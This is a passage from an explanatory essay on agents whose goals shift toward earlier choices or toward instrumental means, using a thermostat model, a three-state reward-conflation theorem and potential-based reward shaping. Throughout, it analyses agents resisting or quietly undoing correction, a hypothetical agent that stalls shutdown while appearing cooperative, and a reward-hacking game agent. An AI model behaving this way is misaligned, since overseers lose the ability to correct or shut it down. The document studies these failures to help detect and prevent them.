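Suppose the office manager offers to set the temperature to whatever the staff want. An agent with its original utility should accept. If the gap is above 1, it would give up as much as κ to have the manager do this, since it would otherwise have to adjust the temperature itself.

The attached agent may refuse correction. If the staff want 23 degrees and the agent has settled on 21.5, its current utility is −2.25 and would fall to −4.5 at 23 degrees, so it would give up as much as 2.25 in utility to stop the manager. In general, it would give up as much as w²d². This equals the loss, measured by the original utility, that the correction would remove, but only because the weights in the current utility add up to 1.

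The manager's help would also save κ for an agent that hasn't yet re-evaluated. If the gap is large enough that the agent would re-evaluate on its own, it accepts the correction when w²d² is below κ. With a gap of 3 and κ = 1, it accepts for any w below 1/3. An agent with w = 0.1 would give up as much as 0.91 to have the manager set the temperature, even though 23 degrees isn't quite what it wants. So willingness to accept correction is weak evidence that an agent's utility has not changed.

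With a gap of 1.5, the agent with w = 0.5 would stay at 20 degrees without the correction. Its current utility is −1.125 at both 20 and 21.5 degrees, so it would not give up anything to accept or avoid the correction.

The correction may not last. Once the manager has set the thermostat to θ, the agent could re-evaluate and drift back towards the old setting. This gains it w²d², which is worth the effort only if the gap d is above √κ / w, or 2 degrees with the numbers in the table. If the staff want 23, the agent will undo the manager's correction. If they want 21.5, it will leave the thermostat alone, because the inertia that would have kept it at 20 now keeps it at 21.5. An overseer may therefore mistake an agent for which resisting isn't worth the effort for one that agrees with the correction.

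### An attachment that follows the latest choice

So far the agent has stayed attached to 20 degrees whatever it did later. Suppose it instead becomes attached to the setting it chose last, much as a habit can follow recent consumption. When the staff want 23 degrees, the agent first moves to 21.5. It then becomes attached to 21.5, so it moves to 22.25 at the next re-evaluation and to 22.63 at the one after. Each re-evaluation leaves the gap to 23 degrees w times as large as it was before.

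After n re-evaluations, the gap is wⁿd. With w = 0.5, four re-evaluations reduce a gap of 3 to less than 0.2. With w = 0.9, it takes 22 to close nine tenths of the gap. As long as w is below 1, the agent gets arbitrarily close to the right temperature if it keeps re-evaluating and the staff don't change their minds again.

A re-evaluation cost can interrupt this. At κ = 1, the agent stops at 21.5 because the remaining gap of 1.5 is too small for it to reconsider. This is ordinary stickiness, and prompting the agent to think again would bring it closer to the target. An agent permanently attached to 20 degrees would stay at 21.5 no matter how often it was prompted. An error that persists through unlimited free re-evaluation therefore requires a frozen x₀, and repeated prompting is a simple way to check for one.

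x₀ is more likely to freeze if the agent has stopped learning. If it goes on learning from its own choices, the liking may move with them. The claim that re-evaluation leads to the right choice could then hold in the long run, though it fails at every single step.

### When a slight change leads to the worst outcome

The heating agent can respond to a slight attachment by choosing a slightly different temperature. Many agents have no such option. Marklund and colleagues study an example with three states, in which giving a little weight to a means can turn the best possible behaviour into the worst:

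- In the common state, the reward is 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε at each step.
- It then reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there or move on.
- If it moves on, it reaches the terminal goal, receives a large reward M, and returns to the common state.

In the maze, these states could be looking for a key, carrying one, and opening a chest. The agent maximises its long-run average reward per step. Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. It takes about 100 steps to leave the common state, one to pass through the instrumental goal and one to collect the reward. A full round therefore takes about 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, an average of 0.186 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal forever earns an average of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

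Marklund and colleagues then replace the true reward, r, with a mixture of reward and value:

(1 − β)r + βV

They call this conflation, and its degree, β, ranges from 0 to 1. V is the value function under the best policy. Adding a constant to the mixture or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policy is best.

Their Theorem 1 concerns policies that maximise such a mixture. For any positive β, if M is large enough and ε small enough, the best policy for the mixture goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning an average true reward of −1. No positive β is therefore safe in every environment of this kind, although a small β avoids disaster in some of them.

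Their formulas also show where the change happens in a particular case. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, if the value of the common state is 0, the value of the instrumental goal is about 18.6. The mixture then gives these averages:

| β | Mixed reward from completing rounds | Mixed reward from staying at the instrumental goal | Average true reward of the policy the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.186 | −1 | 0.186 |
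| 0.05 | 0.196 | −0.019 | 0.186 |
| 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.186 |
| 0.062 | 0.198 | 0.217 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.205 | 0.963 | −1 |

Up to a β of about 0.061, the conflation does no harm at all. Just above that, the agent stops opening chests for good.

The best policy changes abruptly because the agent's average reward depends on how much of its time it spends in each state. The terminal goal gives a reward of 20, but the agent can be there for only one step in 102, so it adds less than 0.2 to the average. The agent can spend all its time at the instrumental goal and receive the mixture's reward there at every step. Marklund and colleagues represent the possible shares of time as a triangle with one corner for each simple policy. At least one corner is always optimal, and a small change in the rewards can change which one. A mix of the two policies is optimal only at the exact β where they tie.

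A conflation of 0.061 is a small share of the mixture, but it raises the reward for standing at the instrumental goal by about 1.2 per step, when the best policy averages only 0.186. If no state's reward changes by more than ε, no policy's average reward changes by more than ε, so the agent loses at most 2ε in average reward by choosing according to the altered rewards. Small errors in reward per step therefore still cause only small losses. The theorem shows that a small weight on value doesn't guarantee this, because value can be many times larger than the average reward.

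The size of the effect depends heavily on the environment. If the agent could leave the common state ten times as quickly (ε = 0.1), the threshold would rise from 0.061 to about 0.166. If M were 200 and ε were 0.001, the threshold would fall to about 0.006.

The two agents also differ in how much they would give up to avoid correction. The heating agent would give up exactly as much as the loss from its error, measured by the original utility. At β = 0.062, the three-state agent would give up only about 0.019 per step to keep standing at the instrumental goal, although its behaviour earns 1.186 less of the original reward per step than the best policy. A small incentive might be enough to correct it. At β = 0.1 it would give up about 0.76 per step, so resistance grows quickly with β even though the agent's behaviour and the loss stay the same.

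### From human choices to an agent's own drives

Marklund and colleagues focus mainly on a different source of error, which arises when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. In a standard method, developers show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and assume that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, as Alice would if she chose vegetables for her health.

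Their Theorem 2 assumes that people judge each clip by its reward plus the value of its final state. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, the comparisons link all the states, and data is unlimited, the method learns the value function up to a constant. This is complete conflation (β = 1), and more data won't reduce it. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. Under complete conflation, the three-state agent gets stuck even when the terminal goal gives very little reward. At ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough.

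They expect the problem to be worst in environments that meet two conditions:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

These conditions are a conjecture about richer environments, since Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

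The closest real case that Marklund and colleagues give is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent in 2018 on a reward learned from human feedback. The agent must climb a ladder on the way to a key, after which the level ends. It can therefore collect the level's final reward only once, but it can stand on the ladder any number of times. Marklund and colleagues report that the agent stayed on the top rung instead of continuing through the game. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which suggests that people's approval of progress had become a reward for being on the ladder. The case fits both conditions, but it is a single illustration, and nobody measured β.

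They also apply the idea to correction. Suppose a developer wants an agent to shut down, and the learned reward gives some credit for each step towards shutting down. The agent can earn nothing more once it shuts down, so it may do better by repeating the first steps indefinitely. It would look cooperative at every stage but never finish. This hypothetical case shows how an agent could resist correction without objecting to being switched off.

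In all of these cases, the mistake is in the reward that people gave the agent. Applying the theorem to an agent that has come to want its own means is an inference. The mathematics still holds if the agent maximises the mixture, wherever the mixture came from, but the mixture may have a different form. The theorem uses the exact value function, while the agent's stored values may be rough or outdated. A new want might also attach to a few memorable objects rather than to everything in proportion to its usefulness.

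However, only one state matters for the jump, so the exact form may not be needed. In the example with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that has the true reward plus a bonus of 1.2 per step at the instrumental goal also stays there. A bonus for carrying a key could have the same effect as conflation even if the agent valued everything else correctly. The agent also has to plan well enough to discover that staying yields more reward. One that can't look far ahead might keep completing rounds because it always has.

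### Stored value that does no harm

Not every reward for a means leads to this result. Designers often add rewards for progress to help an agent learn, a practice known as reward shaping, but this can go badly wrong. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for making progress. The agent rode in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly without reaching its goal.

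Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, as in temporal-difference learning. The agent gains potential when it enters a good position and loses it again on leaving. This is known as potential-based shaping, and Ng and colleagues prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

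In the three-state example, suppose the potential of each state is its value: 0 for the common state, about 18.6 for the instrumental goal and 19.8 for the terminal goal. With no discounting, the agent gains 18.6 when it reaches the instrumental goal, gains another 1.2 when it moves on to the terminal goal, and loses 19.8 when it returns to the common state, so a full round adds nothing. Staying at the instrumental goal adds 18.6 − 18.6 = 0 at each step, so the agent still earns −1 there and still has a reason to move on. The stored values are the same as under complete conflation, but the agent now receives the differences between them instead of the full values at every step.

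The proof for the discounted case works in the same way. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds up the additional rewards along a whole path. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the path has T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can't change where it started, and the other term approaches zero as the path gets longer. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

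If the task ends after a limited number of steps, the final term may not shrink. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must then be zero wherever the task can end. Suppose holding a key has a potential of 0.8, there is no discounting, and the game can end while the agent is holding one. The agent then keeps the 0.8 it gained on picking up the key, which amounts to a bonus for ending the game with a key.

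Ng and colleagues also show that the form is necessary. Any other change to the reward, apart from simple rescaling, can lead to worse policies in some environment unless the designer knows more about the environment in advance. A bonus for keys might still be harmless in a particular maze, but its form alone can't guarantee that.

Potential-based shaping is also closely connected to caches. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives the additional shaping rewards with one that receives only the ordinary reward but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Given the same experiences, the two make the same updates throughout, and they behave identically under almost all the usual ways of choosing actions.

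A stored value that serves as a starting estimate is therefore equivalent to shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, an agent can start with a high estimate for keys and, with enough experience, still learn the best policy for chests. This makes precise the distinction between a valuation that remains an estimate and one that has become part of what the agent wants. Reaching the best policy also depends on the agent continuing to learn, and learning can take a very long time if the estimates start too low, because the agent may rarely explore far enough to find the goal.

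Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, extend the idea to agents that maximise average reward, as the three-state agent does. They describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for finding litter, which tends to appear near people. A designer might advise it always to keep a person in sight. This helps, but a robot that never broke the rule would let litter build up elsewhere. They turn such advice into potentials. In their experiments, agents given imperfect advice in this form still learned the best policy, and learned it faster than agents with no advice, while agents that had to obey the advice failed to learn it.

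The method allows potentials for actions as well as states. The values the agent learns are then too low by exactly the potential of each action, so it has to add the potentials back before it chooses. It can do this only if it has a separate record of them, which exists when a designer has written the potentials down but may not exist when a network acquired its stored values in training.

Another approach uses an action's advantage as the reward. The advantage measures how much the agent loses by taking that action instead of the best one. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues showing that using the exact advantage preserves the original best policies. In the average-reward case, the advantage equals the original reward plus the expected change in value, minus a constant, so using it as the reward is a form of potential-based shaping. In the three-state example, staying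 at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −1.19 and moving on has an advantage of 0. But in Knox and colleagues' experiments, agents did poorly when the learned advantage was only approximate.

The original guarantee also assumes that the potentials stay fixed, but a learned agent's value estimates change as it learns. Bahrpeyma notes that later work extends the result to potentials that change over time, but that there is limited theory on how such changes interact with the methods used to train large networks. An agent whose stored values enter its reward only as differences should therefore be safe in principle, but showing that a particular trained system is safe would require testing it.

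### What the usual remedies do

If an agent with its original utility is slow to adjust, a developer can remind it to think again, make information cheaper, raise the stakes or train it further. All four help. The same is true of an agent whose stored values act only as potentials or starting estimates, as long as it can still update them. When utility has changed, the same remedies have different effects:

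| Remedy | Original utility, but out of date | Attached to a frozen old choice | Conflation in the three-state example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Leads to full adjustment | Leads to partial adjustment, once | Doesn't help, and can make the agent get stuck |
| Cheaper information or planning | Makes full adjustment happen sooner | Makes partial adjustment happen sooner, but corrections are also easier to undo | Same as a reminder |
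| Higher stakes | Make full adjustment happen sooner | Close more of the gap only if the original goal gains weight relative to the old choice | Help if the bonus for the means is fixed, but can do harm if it grows with the reward |
| Retraining | Updates the stored belief or action | Reduces the loss gradually as w falls | Has no visible effect until β falls below the threshold |

A reminder lets the heating agent re-evaluate without the cost κ. When the staff want 21.5 degrees, the agent moves from 20 to 20.75, and the loss falls from 2.25 to 0.56. When they want 23, it has already re-evaluated, so the reminder has no effect. If the agent's attachment follows its latest choice, repeated reminders gradually bring it to the temperature the staff want.

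In the three-state example, a reminder can be harmful because stickiness can protect the original goal. Suppose an agent with β = 0.1 learned to complete rounds before its utility changed and has continued out of habit. It earns an average of 0.186 per step by the original reward. If a developer prompts it to work out its best policy again, it will find that it prefers to stay at the instrumental goal, and its average will drop to −1.

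Reducing the effort of re-evaluation has a similar drawback. If κ falls from 1 to 0.25, the heating agent reconsiders at a gap of 1 degree instead of 2. When the staff want 21.5, it now moves from 20 to 20.75 without a reminder. But if the manager had already set the thermostat to 21.5, the agent would now lower it to 20.75.

Raising the stakes produces a fuller correction only if it changes the relative weights of the agent's goals. Multiplying the heating agent's whole current utility by four makes it re-evaluate sooner, but it still moves only halfway to the temperature the staff want. If only the part that depends on the staff's wishes is multiplied by four, the agent moves to 22.4 degrees when they want 23.

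Raising the reward for the terminal goal can free a stuck three-state agent if the value it places on the means is fixed, but can cause it to get stuck if that value grows with the reward. With a fixed bonus of 2 per step at the instrumental goal, the agent moves on again once the terminal reward exceeds 101. But if β is fixed and the agent's stored values keep up with the rewards, a larger terminal reward also makes it value the means more. Raising this reward, M, from 20 to 200 lowers the threshold above which β makes the agent stick from 0.061 to about 0.015. An agent with β = 0.03 would behave perfectly at the smaller reward and get stuck at the larger one.

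Of these remedies, only retraining could remove the new want itself, but it may also leave the want intact. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the preference for cheeses mostly survived later training. If retraining does reduce the want, a developer can see the heating agent improve. When the staff want 23 degrees and w falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the agent moves from 21.5 to 22.25 degrees, and the loss falls by three quarters.

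Reducing the three-state agent's β from 0.5 to 0.1 would not change what the agent does, but reducing it further to 0.05 would restore the best policy. A developer who judged retraining only by the agent's behaviour might therefore give up just before it worked. If β ended at 0.05, the same developer might conclude that the want had gone, even though raising the reward for opening a chest from 20 to 200 could bring the problem back.
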